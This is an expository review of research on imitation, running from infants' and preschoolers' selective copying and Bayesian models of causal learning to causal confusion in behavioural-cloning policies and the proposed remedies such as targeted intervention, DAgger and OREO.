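The adult in this study did not shiver or say that she was cold, so the infants may not have realised that she had to hold the blanket. If so, the rational imitation account could still be right. But Heimann and colleagues describe an experiment by Zmyj and colleagues in which 12-month-olds seemed to take an adult's constraints into account without any verbal cue. The experimenters had to tie the adult's hands to the table; covering them was not enough.

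Distraction and posture do not explain the lack of a difference any better. The blanket still covered the adult's body and kept her hands off the table, so both accounts predict less copying. The evidence suggests that a demonstrator's circumstances can change what infants copy, but the effect depends on details of the procedure in ways that no account fully explains.

### "Woops!" and "There!"

An exclamation requires less reasoning, because the infant does not have to work out what else the adult could have done. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, had 20 infants watch an adult perform pairs of actions on objects, each pair followed by an interesting result. The adult said "There!" to mark some actions as intentional and "Woops!" to mark others as accidental. When the infants had a turn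 at producing the result, they copied almost twice as many of the intentional actions as the accidental ones.

The younger infants may have contributed little to this difference. Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues (2013), in *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation*, gave a similar test to 37 infants aged 14 months, but replaced the exclamations with two unfamiliar Greek words, so only the tone of voice showed which action was a mistake. Over eight turns, the infants copied an average of 5.41 intentional and 5.05 accidental actions, which was not a reliable difference. In an earlier study by Sakkalou and Gattis, infants as a group did not prefer the intentional actions until 16 months.

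Parents' reports also suggest that many children learn to recognise other people's mistakes after 14 months. In *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021) asked parents whether their child understood what it means for others to make mistakes, such as dropping a plate by accident. They estimate that a quarter of children understand this by 16 to 17 months, half by 18 to 19 months and three quarters by 22 to 23 months.

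Infants might avoid an action just because an unhappy sound followed it, without understanding that the adult hadn't meant to do it. Sakkalou and colleagues have some evidence against this from a different game they had given the same infants a month earlier, in which an adult made a toy animal hop along a board. When there was a house or a tower at the end, about a third of the infants put their animal there and only about a tenth made it hop. When the board was bare, 19% made it hop and 3% put it at the far end. The infants seemed to treat the hopping as incidental when there was a house or tower to reach, and as the goal when there wasn't.

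Infants who copied the apparent goal in the animal game also tended to favour the intentional actions a month later (r = 0.46). Nobody had marked a mistake in the animal game, so a dislike of unhappy sounds would not explain the link. The correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between infants.

### What a marked mistake leaves open

"Woops!" is about the simplest corrective signal possible. It marks one action as a mistake, and a learner can use it without knowing how the object works or why the demonstrator slipped. In the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, infants could leave out the whole action.

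Outside the laboratory, a mistake often affects only one feature of an action that is otherwise right. If a father pours milk into a cup and says "Woops!", he may have poured too much, poured too fast or used the wrong cup. If at least one of these was wrong, the exclamation fits all 2^3 − 1 = 7 possibilities. A child can't solve the problem by leaving out the whole action, because then the child would get no milk.

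The father can help by trying again. If he pours the same amount into the same cup, but more slowly, and says "There!", the child can tell that he poured too fast the first time, because nothing else has changed. If he also switches cups, she cannot tell whether the cup or the speed was the problem.

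## A musical toy and the statistics of repeated demonstrations

A demonstrator who performs a task several times will usually vary it a little, and the variations can show which steps are unnecessary even if she never says "Woops!". *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of somebody who wipes her hands before opening a jar of peanut butter. A child who watches once may think the wiping is part of making a sandwich. After watching a few more times, the child may notice that the demonstrator always turns the lid but only sometimes wipes her hands.

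In most puzzle-box experiments, children saw only one way to get the reward, so they had nothing to compare it with. Buchsbaum and colleagues showed preschoolers several sequences of actions on a toy, some of which made it play music. They also built a Bayesian model of an ideal learner to calculate how strongly each pattern of music and silence supported leaving a step out.

### Which sequences could have caused the music

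Suppose an adult knocks on the toy (A), rolls it (B) and squishes it (C), and it plays music. The model's candidate causes are all three actions (ABC), the last two (BC) and the last one alone (C). If the adult then flips the toy (D) before rolling and squishing it, DBC becomes a fourth candidate.

A hypothesis h is a set of candidates, each of which is enough to make the toy play. Four candidates make 2^4 = 16 possible sets, including the empty one. A sequence produces music if it ends in any member of the set, so both ABC and DBC work under the hypothesis {BC}. The likelihood p(d | h) is 1 if the set correctly predicts all the demonstrations d, and 0 if it gets any of them wrong. Bayes' rule combines this with the prior p(h), the learner's belief in each set before the demonstrations:

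p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

The demonstrations eliminate some sets and leave the relative odds of the others as they were.

Suppose ABC and DBC both produce music, and the learner started with no preference among the 16 sets. Twelve of the sets contain BC or C, and either of these explains both results. Of the other four, only {ABC, DBC} explains both. So 13 sets remain, each with a probability of 1/13.

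The learner still has to choose what to do with the toy. In the model, she picks a surviving set in proportion to its probability and then performs one of its members at random:

p(a | d) = Σ p(a | h) p(h | d)

Here a is the sequence she performs, the sum runs over all the sets, and p(a | h) is 1 divided by the number of members in h if h contains a, and 0 otherwise. The table adds up the contributions of the 13 sets.

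| Size of the set | Contribution to BC, and likewise to C | Contribution to ABC, and likewise to DBC |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 × 1 | none |
| Two members | 3 × 1/2 | 3 × 1/2 |
| Three members | 3 × 1/3 | 3 × 1/3 |
| Four members | 1 × 1/4 | 1 × 1/4 |
| Total | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Total divided by 13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The learner is therefore somewhat more likely to try BC or C than either of the full sequences, although she has never seen anyone perform BC or C alone. (The paper gives 0.28 for each of the shorter sequences, apparently because it cut off the last digit.)

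If DBC produces silence instead, the learner can rule out every set that contains DBC, BC or C, because any of these would have made the toy play. Only ABC can then explain the earlier music, so the learner performs ABC with probability 1. The learner can therefore use failures, as well as repeated successes without a step, to infer whether the step was necessary.

### The belief that adults waste no actions

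Children don't start without preferences. Earlier research suggested that they expect an effect to have few causes, and that they expect adults not to do anything superfluous. Buchsbaum and colleagues represent these two expectations by the parameters p and β. Each candidate sequence a, containing |a| actions, belongs to the set of true causes with probability

p_a = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) e^(−β(|a| − 2)))

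The prior probability of a set is proportional to the product of p_a for every candidate in it and 1 − p_a for every candidate left out. With p = 0.5 and β = 0, all 16 sets are equally likely, as in the example above. Lowering p favours sets with fewer causes. Raising β favours longer sequences, which include more of the adult's actions.

The values that best fitted the children's behaviour were p = 0.1 and β = 1.4. With these values, a three-action sequence has a 31% chance of being a cause before any demonstration, compared with 10% for a two-action sequence and 3% for a single action. After ABC and DBC have both succeeded, the learner chooses each with probability 0.28, BC with 0.34 and C with 0.09. BC is the most likely single choice because it is the longest sequence common to both successes, but the learner has a 57% chance of performing one of the two full sequences.

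Most of this copying comes from β. If p stays at 0.1 and β is 0, the chance of performing a full sequence is only 13%. The hypothesis {BC} explains both successes with one cause, whereas {ABC, DBC} needs two, which a low p makes unlikely. With β at 1.4, long sequences are so plausible that {ABC, DBC} becomes the most probable set, at about 41%, with {BC} at 22%. A learner who trusts adults not to waste actions would find it more likely that the toy has two separate three-step causes than that the adult twice began with a useless step.

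### Three patterns of music and silence

In the first experiment, an adult showed a toy to 81 children aged three to five. The toy was either a rubbery ball or a stuffed toy with rings and tabs. She told them that it played music but that she hadn't played with it yet and didn't know how to make it go. Then she tried five sequences of three actions, naming each action and performing each sequence twice. She acted pleased when the toy played and disappointed when it didn't. The experimenters played the music by remote control, so they could decide which sequences succeeded.

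Each child saw one of three patterns, and then had a turn. The table shows what 27 children did after each pattern.

| Pattern | Sequences with music | Sequences without music | Copied three actions | Only BC | Only C | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC, three times | DEC, EDC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| BC | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| C | ABC, DBC, EBC, ADC, AEC | None | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

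Each action appeared equally often in each position in all three patterns, so the children had to use the outcomes, not just how often they had seen an action, to choose what to copy. Only one child dropped the first action after the ABC pattern, compared with seven after the BC pattern, in which the first action varied but the music still played. If children automatically treated every step before a success as necessary, as Lyons and colleagues proposed for the puzzle box, they should have copied all three actions after both patterns.

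The BC pattern was also more varied than the ABC pattern, so it might have confused the children into acting at random. The C pattern tests this because it contains the same sequences as the BC pattern, but all of them succeed. If the seven children had performed BC out of confusion, some children should have done so after the C pattern too. None did, and eight performed only C, which nobody had done after the BC pattern. This difference is the best evidence in the experiment that children used the outcomes to decide how much to leave out.

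The model matches the overall trend well, with a correlation of 0.93 between its predictions and the children's choices. With the fitted values, an ideal learner copies all three actions about 78% of the time after the ABC pattern and about 51% after the BC pattern. The children copied all three 87% and 59% of the time, respectively, when "other" responses are excluded. Younger and older children did not differ.

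Children still often copied the full sequence when the evidence favoured a shorter one, but copying was also safe, because ABC had already produced music and in the model a sequence that works once always works. Under the fitted prior, BC has only a 79% chance of working by itself after the BC pattern. A child who just wanted music could do no better than repeat a full sequence, so those who tried BC probably also wanted to save effort or find out how the toy worked. The choice rule does not account for this. It makes a learner favour the sequences most likely to be causes in their own right, even though adding a useless step to a cause would do no harm.

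### The same evidence from a teacher

In the second experiment, an adult who claimed to know the toy showed the BC pattern to 27 other children. She said she would show them how it worked, including some things that made it play music and some that didn't, and she commented on each result as if she had expected it. Otherwise the demonstration was almost the same.

Of the 27 taught children, 14 copied three actions, none performed BC alone and 13 did something else. Of the 27 who watched the clueless adult, ten copied three actions, seven performed BC alone and ten did something else. In *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes* (2012), Buchsbaum and three co-authors write that "almost all" of the taught children reproduced a complete sequence, but only about half did. The striking difference is that no taught child gave the two-action response (p < 0.01 for the comparison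 of two- and three-action responses). The children who watched the clueless adult came from the first experiment, so the experimenters had not randomly assigned children between the two adults.

Buchsbaum and colleagues explain the difference by what the child assumes about how the adult chose her actions. They write e for the outcome and add a term for this choice:

p(h | a, e) ∝ p(e | h, a) p(a | h) p(h)

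An adult who knows nothing about the toy is equally likely to try any sequence, so p(a | h) is the same for every hypothesis and makes no difference. A teacher knows which hypothesis is true and wants the learner to believe it. She chooses each demonstration in proportion to how strongly it would lead the learner to the truth:

p_teacher(a | h) ∝ p_learner(h | a, e)

Suppose the toy either needs ABC or would also play after BC alone, and the child thinks these are equally likely. The teacher will show one sequence that works. If BC is enough, she can show BC, which would make the child certain, or ABC, which would leave the child at 50%. She therefore shows ABC with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. If the toy needs all three actions, she can only show ABC. After seeing her perform ABC, the child should therefore think it three times as likely that the toy needs all three actions as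 that BC is enough. If an adult who was guessing performed ABC, the odds would stay even.

With the parameter values from the first experiment, the teacher version of the model correlated at 0.99 with what the taught children did. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because all 14 responses the model covers were of the same type, and any model that strongly favoured three actions would probably have scored almost as high. The words "how it works" may also have led the children to treat the steps as a rule, as some did in the bell game.

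Whichever explanation is right, a useless habit is harder to drop when it comes from a teacher. Both groups of children saw the same evidence against the first action, but only those who had watched the clueless adult acted on that evidence. Trusting a teacher serves a child well if the teacher knows the toy and leaves out unnecessary steps. But if the teacher has picked up a pointless step herself, that trust can lead the child to keep copying it despite the evidence against it. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that adults in earlier overimitation experiments may also have seemed like teachers, since they often looked at the child or pointed.

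A companion experiment found that children also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of pipes that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reflection. When an adult demonstrated the squeak as "how my toy works", the children then discovered an average of 0.72 of the other three functions. Children who saw her discover the squeak by accident found 1.2, and those who saw no demonstration found 1.15.

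In a fourth group, the adult taught the squeak with the same eye contact and words, but then broke off because she had forgotten to write something down. Those children, who had reason to think she might have had more to show, found 1.3 functions. This suggests that children in the full teaching condition explored less because they inferred that the toy had no other functions. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing her teach an adult, who might already have known about the other functions. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, argue that teaching need not reduce exploration.

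### Capuchins and toddlers

If children overimitate partly because they think somebody is teaching them, an animal that does not expect teaching should overimitate less, even if it understands causes and can learn from others. In *Learning Causal Structure in Social, Statistical and Imagined Contexts*, Buchsbaum (2013) explains that a learner can treat a demonstration as a series of events, as the behaviour of somebody pursuing a goal, or as a lesson from somebody who wants to help. In the example with ABC and BC, a person who only wants music is equally likely to use either sequence if both work. Seeing her perform ABC therefore makes it twice as likely that the toy needs all three actions, an effect midway between that of seeing a guesser perform ABC and that of seeing a teacher do so.

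Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025), in *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, tested 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys. Each saw a demonstrator perform two actions before a reward appeared. The experimenters varied how plausible it was that the actions had caused the reward, and how intentional and communicative the demonstrator was. Both species learned from the demonstrations, and both the plausibility of the actions and the demonstrator's communicative cues affected what they copied. After comparing the behaviour with their models, the researchers concluded that children may be unique in taking such cues as a sign of teaching. A monkey might, for example, pay closer attention to a person who addresses it but not infer that every step she shows is necessary.

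Human toddlers do not seem to make this inference either. In *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020) gave the children's version of the task to 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months. An adult performed two actions, such as spinning a dial and then pulling a lever, and a sticker came out. Only the second action was necessary. The first was sometimes on the same box and sometimes on a separate one, where it was unlikely to have any effect. The adult either read a clipboard while she moved the parts, watched what she was doing without looking at the child, or made eye contact and called the child by name.

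The older children usually copied both actions after the adult had addressed them, even if the first action was on the separate box. They were less likely to copy an implausible action if she had acted deliberately but ignored them. Toddlers copied the first action less when it was on the separate box, but whether the adult addressed them made no significant difference. Overall, the toddlers performed the first action in 12% of their successful attempts, while the older children performed both actions in 67% of theirs.

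Tecwyn and colleagues think toddlers may not yet understand that another person intends to teach them. But toddlers also seemed to doubt that a reward could need two actions. The best-fitting model gave single-action causes a 93% prior probability, so a teacher could do little to persuade them otherwise. This belief may have come partly from the experiment, because every toddler began with a session in which one action was enough to get a sticker.

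### Where the list of actions comes from

The model starts with a list of separate actions. The experimenter gave children similar help by saying, for instance, that she would try rolling the toy, then shaking it, then knocking on it. But a learner who watches somebody make a sandwich has to work out where one action ends and the next begins. Adults can do this from outcomes alone. *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes* describes an experiment in which adults watched continuous videos where every combination of three small movements occurred equally often, but music always followed one combination. They easily identified that combination, and also judged that its movements belonged together better than those in the other combinations. Even the model that Buchsbaum and colleagues developed for this kind of video has to be given a list of the small movements.

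The musical-toy model can also drop steps only from the beginning of a sequence. Its candidates for ABC are ABC, BC and C, so it cannot represent a toy that needs A and C but not B. If the demonstrator scratches her nose halfway through, a learner who follows this model can discard the scratch only by discarding everything before it.

Outcomes in the model are perfectly reliable. If a correct sequence instead failed one time in ten, the silence after DBC would multiply the odds of {ABC} over {BC} by ten but would no longer rule {BC} out. A learner with a strong prior for {BC} might then need several failures to change her mind. Some activities have no visible outcome. Marin and colleagues describe Nahua children who help prepare bread for the spirits of their ancestors on the Day of the Dead. Even after watching many times, a child sees no outcome that shows which steps the spirits require.

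The children's behaviour also leaves part of the model untested. In the first experiment, 25 of the 81 children performed neither a successful three-action sequence nor one of the shorter sequences in the model's predictions. Some seemed to be exploring and a few made mistakes. Each child also had only one turn, so the results can't show whether, after the BC pattern, each child was unsure whether to perform two or three actions, as the model implies, or some were convinced that three were necessary and others that two were enough.

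## A driving policy that brakes when the brake light is on

The children with the musical toy could use its music and silences to work out which actions mattered, but a policy trained by behavioural cloning has only recordings of what the expert saw and did. To illustrate how this can lead to causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues described a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

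Suppose an engineer trains two identical networks on the same recordings. Model A gets the whole camera image, with windscreen and dashboard, while model B gets the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only model B drives well on the road. Model A drives worse despite having more information, because it brakes only when the brake light on the dashboard is already on, and that light is an effect of braking. The car is a thought experiment, and the paper's actual experiments used video games and simulated control tasks.

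### Why held-out recordings hide the fault

Such a policy can look very accurate. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, and in one minute of driving the driver brakes once, for three seconds, because a pedestrian steps out. She is braking in 30 of the 600 images. The light in each image shows whether she was braking one image earlier. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on makes only two mistakes. It misses the first image of the stop, when the light is still off, and it brakes for one image too long at the end. It agrees with her in 99.7% of the images.

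A policy that brakes for pedestrians but fails to detect them in a tenth of the images in which it should brake makes three mistakes. It scores slightly worse on the recordings than the policy that follows the brake light, but on the road it would stop the car. The policy that follows the light would never start braking, because the light stays off until somebody brakes.

The brake light correlates with braking because the pedestrian made the driver brake a moment earlier, which turned on the light, and she keeps braking while the pedestrian is still in the road. In the recordings, she brakes in 29 of the 30 images with the light on (97%) and in 1 of the 570 with the light off (0.2%). If somebody switched the light on and off by hand, she would brake in 5% of the images either way. Testing the policy on held-out recordings cannot show that the light has no effect on her braking, because her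 braking controls the light in those recordings too, whereas the policy's own actions control it once the policy drives.

### Better predictions, worse driving

As evidence from realistic driving, de Haan and colleagues reproduced figures from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained policies on 2.5 million images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. The policies received a front view of the road and an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also showed the car's recent path. When a car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's own driver intervened.

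| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The paper uses "perplexity" to mean the average negative log-probability that the policy assigned to the expert's action. If the logarithms are natural, the policy with history gave the expert's actions a typical probability of 43%, compared with 37% for the policy without history. The policy with history predicted the expert better but collided almost twice as often.

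The collision rates varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55. But when Wang and colleagues drew the plan with north at the top instead of the direction of travel, history again improved the predictions while collisions rose from 2.46 to 6.60 per 100 m.

De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. Wang and colleagues attribute it to behavioural cloning overfitting the expert's data. A direct test would have been to change the drawn path, keep the rest of the scene fixed, and see whether the policy's action changed. Part of the loss may have another cause. Adding a road map, which contains nothing about past actions, also shortened the distance between interventions, though only to 218.94.

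De Haan and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they controlled the misleading cue. They used the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In the "confounded" version of each task, the policy also received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit printed on the screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no digit.

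Every policy reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the original policies approached the expert's score, while the confounded policies needed many more to match them or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had lower held-out error than the original but played worse.

Newer driving systems have the same weakness. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) calls causal confusion a principal obstacle to greater autonomy and notes that the usual error measured on recorded drives changes little when researchers remove the camera input. *CausalVAD* (2026) gives a modern counterpart to the brake light. If other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, a planner may learn to slow down at every intersection, whatever the other cars are doing.

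### One network for eight explanations

The remedy proposed by de Haan and colleagues starts from a list of candidate explanations. Each input either influences the expert's action or does not, so n inputs allow 2^n possible causal graphs. MountainCar has three inputs in its confounded version, the car's position, its velocity and the previous action, and therefore eight graphs. A graph G is a row of ones and zeros that says which inputs to keep:

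- (1, 1, 0) keeps position and velocity and hides the previous action, which is correct.
- (1, 1, 1) keeps everything, like ordinary cloning.
- (0, 0, 1) leaves only the previous action, so the policy can do little except repeat itself.
- (0, 0, 0) hides everything, so the policy can only learn how often the expert takes each action.
- (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) each hide either position or velocity, although the policy needs both.

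Training eight separate networks would be feasible, but with 30 inputs there would be more than a billion. De Haan and colleagues train a single network f to stand for all of them:

π_G(x) = f([x ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means that each input is multiplied by its own one or zero. For every training example, the program draws G at random, hides the inputs marked zero and trains the network to predict the expert's action from the rest. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a hidden velocity from a velocity of zero. After training, the engineer can choose any of the eight policies by setting G.

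She could not tell from the recordings alone which to choose. In the MountainCar demonstrations, the two actual causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the previous action carried 0.654. A standard method of causal discovery would check whether each input still carries information once the previous state and action are known. With those known, all three figures fell almost to zero (0.013, 0.019 and 0.027), because the laws of motion determine the car's present position and velocity from its previous state and action. Under this method, none of the inputs would have counted as a cause.

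### Two ways to search

De Haan and colleagues therefore run the policies and use the results to choose between graphs, a method they call targeted intervention. Its two versions use different sources of information.

In policy execution, the program picks a graph, runs its policy for one episode and records the total reward. It then fits a linear regression that gives each input a weight w_i, based on whether episodes earned more or less reward when the policy could use that input. The next graph is drawn with probability proportional to exp(Σ w_i G_i / τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the program favours graphs with higher predicted reward. After enough episodes, it returns the most probable graph.

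Suppose the weights after some MountainCar episodes are 30 for position, 40 for velocity and −25 for the previous action, and τ is 10. The program then keeps position with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or 95%, velocity with probability 98% and the previous action with probability 8%. The correct graph already has a probability of about 86%. With 30 inputs, the regression needs only 30 weights and a constant instead of a score for each of a billion graphs. It assumes that inputs contribute independently, which is only roughly true if, for example, position is of little use without velocity.

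Expert queries replace the reward with the expert's judgement. The program lets a random mixture of the policies drive and collects the states that they reach. For each state x it computes how much the policies disagree:

D(x) = E_G[KL(π_G(x), π_mix(x))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and π_mix is the average policy. The program shows the expert only the states with the highest D and favors the graphs whose policies match her answers. In MountainCar, a revealing state is one where the car has just begun to roll right after a push to the left. A policy based on position and velocity may push right there, while one that repeats the previous action pushes left, so the expert's answer distinguishes them.

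### Comparison with DAgger, dropout and GAIL

The obvious alternative was DAgger (dataset aggregation), introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). DAgger starts with an ordinary cloned policy. In each of several rounds, the policy acts, the expert corrects it, and the policy is retrained, so the recordings come to include the situations that its own mistakes produce.

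DAgger would soon supply the examples missing from the training data of the policy that follows the brake light. The light would be off as the car approached a pedestrian, and the expert would label each image "brake", so the policy could no longer fit the data by copying the light.

Ross and colleagues also show why correcting the policy's actions in the states it reaches itself matters on long tasks. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε errors in T steps, because one error can lead it into unfamiliar states and cause errors at every later step. With DAgger, the worst case grows with Tε, as long as the expert could recover quickly from the policy's mistakes. Doubling the length of a task therefore quadruples the worst case for cloning but only doubles it for DAgger.

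"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tests DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. More laps by a human expert did not help the cloned policy, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about one lap of new data in each, the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further away and never showed how to get free. Policies trained with DAgger learned to get free.

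The drawback is that DAgger needs many expert answers. On the confounded tasks of de Haan and colleagues, it needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to do about as well as a policy without the extra cue. Targeted queries scored higher than DAgger with far fewer answers and identified the correct graph in both tasks, but they closed only part of the gap to the policy without the cue. Policy execution nearly closed that gap within tens of episodes.

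De Haan and colleagues also compared their method with dropout, which hides random inputs during training but shows all of them when the policy is used. Dropout helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but clearly less than choosing one graph. The policy can still rely on the previous action whenever it is visible. They also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the policy when the network can't. On Hopper, GAIL eventually matched policy execution and beat expert queries, but it took about 1,500 episodes. It never beat chance on any of the Atari games.

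### Where the search breaks down

An Atari screen doesn't come with separate numbers for the ball, the paddle and the printed digit, so De Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers with a β-VAE, a network meant to give each independent feature its own number. This compression lowered the scores even without a misleading digit. Policy execution then recovered the score lost to the digit in Pong and UpNDown, and part of it in Enduro. In Pong, the chosen graph included the numbers for the ball and paddles and excluded those for the digit.

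Expert queries did not help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is only a rough proxy for score. A policy can disagree with the expert often in unimportant moments and still win, or agree almost always and still miss the ball.

The method also depends on the inputs being properly separated. To test this, de Haan and colleagues rotated the three MountainCar inputs, so that each number became a mixture of position, velocity and previous action. Average reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The difference is small for policy execution, and the paper gives no measure of variation for either. Still, one would expect a decline, because no choice of ones and zeros can hide the previous action when every number contains some of it.

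In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the inputs need not be separated in this way. They applied the masking scheme to a simulated two-armed robot that hands a cube from one arm to the other. When they removed six irrelevant cubes that had always been on the table in training, ordinary imitation did much worse, while the masked version's performance fell substantially less.

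They also prove that the rule linking the action to its direct causes can still be learned when the inputs influence one another. This is consistent with the MountainCar result, because after a typical rotation, recovering the position and velocity takes all three numbers. All three therefore count as causes, and the correct graph leaves none of them out. Inputs that blend a cause with a misleading cue are still a problem, even though inputs that influence one another may not be.

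### Hiding objects and choosing the start

Running half-trained policies on a real road is dangerous, so later researchers looked for remedies that need only recordings. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) proposed OREO, which hides whole objects instead of single numbers. A network first gives each part of an image one of up to 512 visual codes, and parts that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, OREO picks each code at random half of the time and hides every part of the image that has it. If the printed digit is often missing, the policy has to learn from the ball as well.

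On 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, OREO achieved a mean score of 105.6%, where 0% is random play and 100% is human play. Ordinary cloning scored 73.2%, and hiding random blocks of the image scored 91.7%. The medians were much closer, at 51.2% for OREO and 44.1% for cloning, so a few games account for much of the gain. In a driving simulator, OREO completed 70% of the routes with one turn, and cloning completed 43%. On longer routes with moving obstacles, OREO completed 30% and cloning 18%.

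OREO helped about as much on the unaltered games, where it raised the mean score from 82.0% to 114.9%. The OREO paper interprets this as evidence that games contain misleading cues of their own, and gives the example of Pong. A policy trained on ordinary Pong images did badly when the score display was covered, while a policy trained with the display covered could play whether it was covered or visible. But the similar gains also suggest that OREO may prevent overfitting in general, rather than specifically stopping policies from copying the printed action.

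The same paper tried to reproduce the method of de Haan and colleagues on these games. Without any interaction, the method averaged 71.7%, slightly below ordinary cloning. That version leaves out the most important step, the search for the right graph. But even 100 episodes of search improved the method only slightly, and it stayed below OREO in most of the six games tested. The likely reason is again that a complicated image is hard to turn into separate features.

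OREO makes a policy less dependent on any one object but does not identify which objects are irrelevant. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) try to identify them without rewards or further questions to the expert. An engineer can often choose how a demonstration starts, and their method uses this. No action precedes the first moment, so if the engineer picks the starting state at random, a feature like the brake light will be unrelated to that state.

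For each observed feature, the method first tests whether its initial value is statistically related to some part of the starting state, such as the car's speed or the distance to a pedestrian. It then tests whether that part of the state is related to the expert's actions over the next few steps. If no part of the state passes both tests, the method permanently hides the feature. It would keep the pedestrian's position in the image, because it depends on the distance to the pedestrian, which affects braking. It would hide the brake light, because at the start the light does not depend on anything in the scene.

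Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost surely never hides a feature that influences the expert. The proof's assumptions include that the expert's way of reacting does not change over time and that she ignores misleading cues. In two simulated control tasks, the resulting policies did much better than ordinary cloning and came close to policies trained with the misleading cue covered by hand. They still fell short of those policies in the harder task, where a robot arm reaches for a dot, probably because the features were not fully separated. The engineer also needs to know the true starting state, which is easier in a simulator than on a street.

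The demonstrator's gaze is another source of information. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while playing Atari games and driving in a simulator, and trained policies to focus on the same parts of the image. The improvement over cloning was 179% larger than the next-best method's on Atari and 76% larger in driving. The method works best if people ignore misleading cues, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that such cues sometimes distract even experts.

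### The objection that nothing is confounded

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that cloned policies latch on to past actions but dispute that the problem is causal. They consider it distribution shift (which they call covariate shift) made worse by feedback. When a policy brakes by mistake, that action becomes part of its next input and leads it to brake again.

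De Haan and colleagues had named the previous state and action as the confounder, but Spencer and colleagues found no true confounder in de Haan's experiments. By definition, the state s and the action a are confounded only if p(a | do(s)) differs from p(a | s), meaning that setting the state would lead to a different action than observing it would. In the experiments, the policy could observe everything that the expert's choice depended on. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, and a network able to represent the expert's rule, ordinary cloning would learn that rule.

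In the minute of driving, for example, the image in which the driver starts to brake shows a pedestrian and a dark brake light, and the image just after she stops braking shows a clear road and a lit brake light. These crossed examples contradict the rule of braking when the light is on. They are only 2 of the 600 images, so a network with little data or capacity may fail to fit them. With enough such images, a sufficiently flexible network would reduce its error further by using the pedestrian to predict braking.

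Both sides are right, but they are describing different probabilities. The light alone is confounded, since the driver brakes in 97% of the images with the light on but would brake in only 5% if somebody switched it on at random. Using the whole image removes the confounding, because once the pedestrian is visible, the light adds no information about whether the driver will brake. A cloned policy receives the whole image, so its mistake comes from limited data or a limited network, as Spencer and colleagues say. The policy still relies on the light, an effect of braking, as if it were a cause.

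Spencer and colleagues support their view with experiments in which ordinary cloning, given 25 expert demonstrations per task, scored −107.8 on MountainCar, where the expert scored −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues and others had reported weak cloning, this time using better optimisation and different types of network, and got "reasonable results". This fits de Haan and colleagues' finding that some confounded policies caught up when given many more demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these tasks are too easy to represent real driving, where many engineers have seen policies come to rely on past actions.

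If they are right, the best remedy depends on what the network can represent and which states the expert has visited. A network that can represent the expert's rule exactly needs only more demonstrations. If it cannot, and its mistakes lead to states the expert never visits, somebody has to show it what to do there, as in DAgger. Spencer and colleagues think many real problems fall between these two cases, where the network cannot represent the rule exactly but the expert visits every important state at least occasionally.

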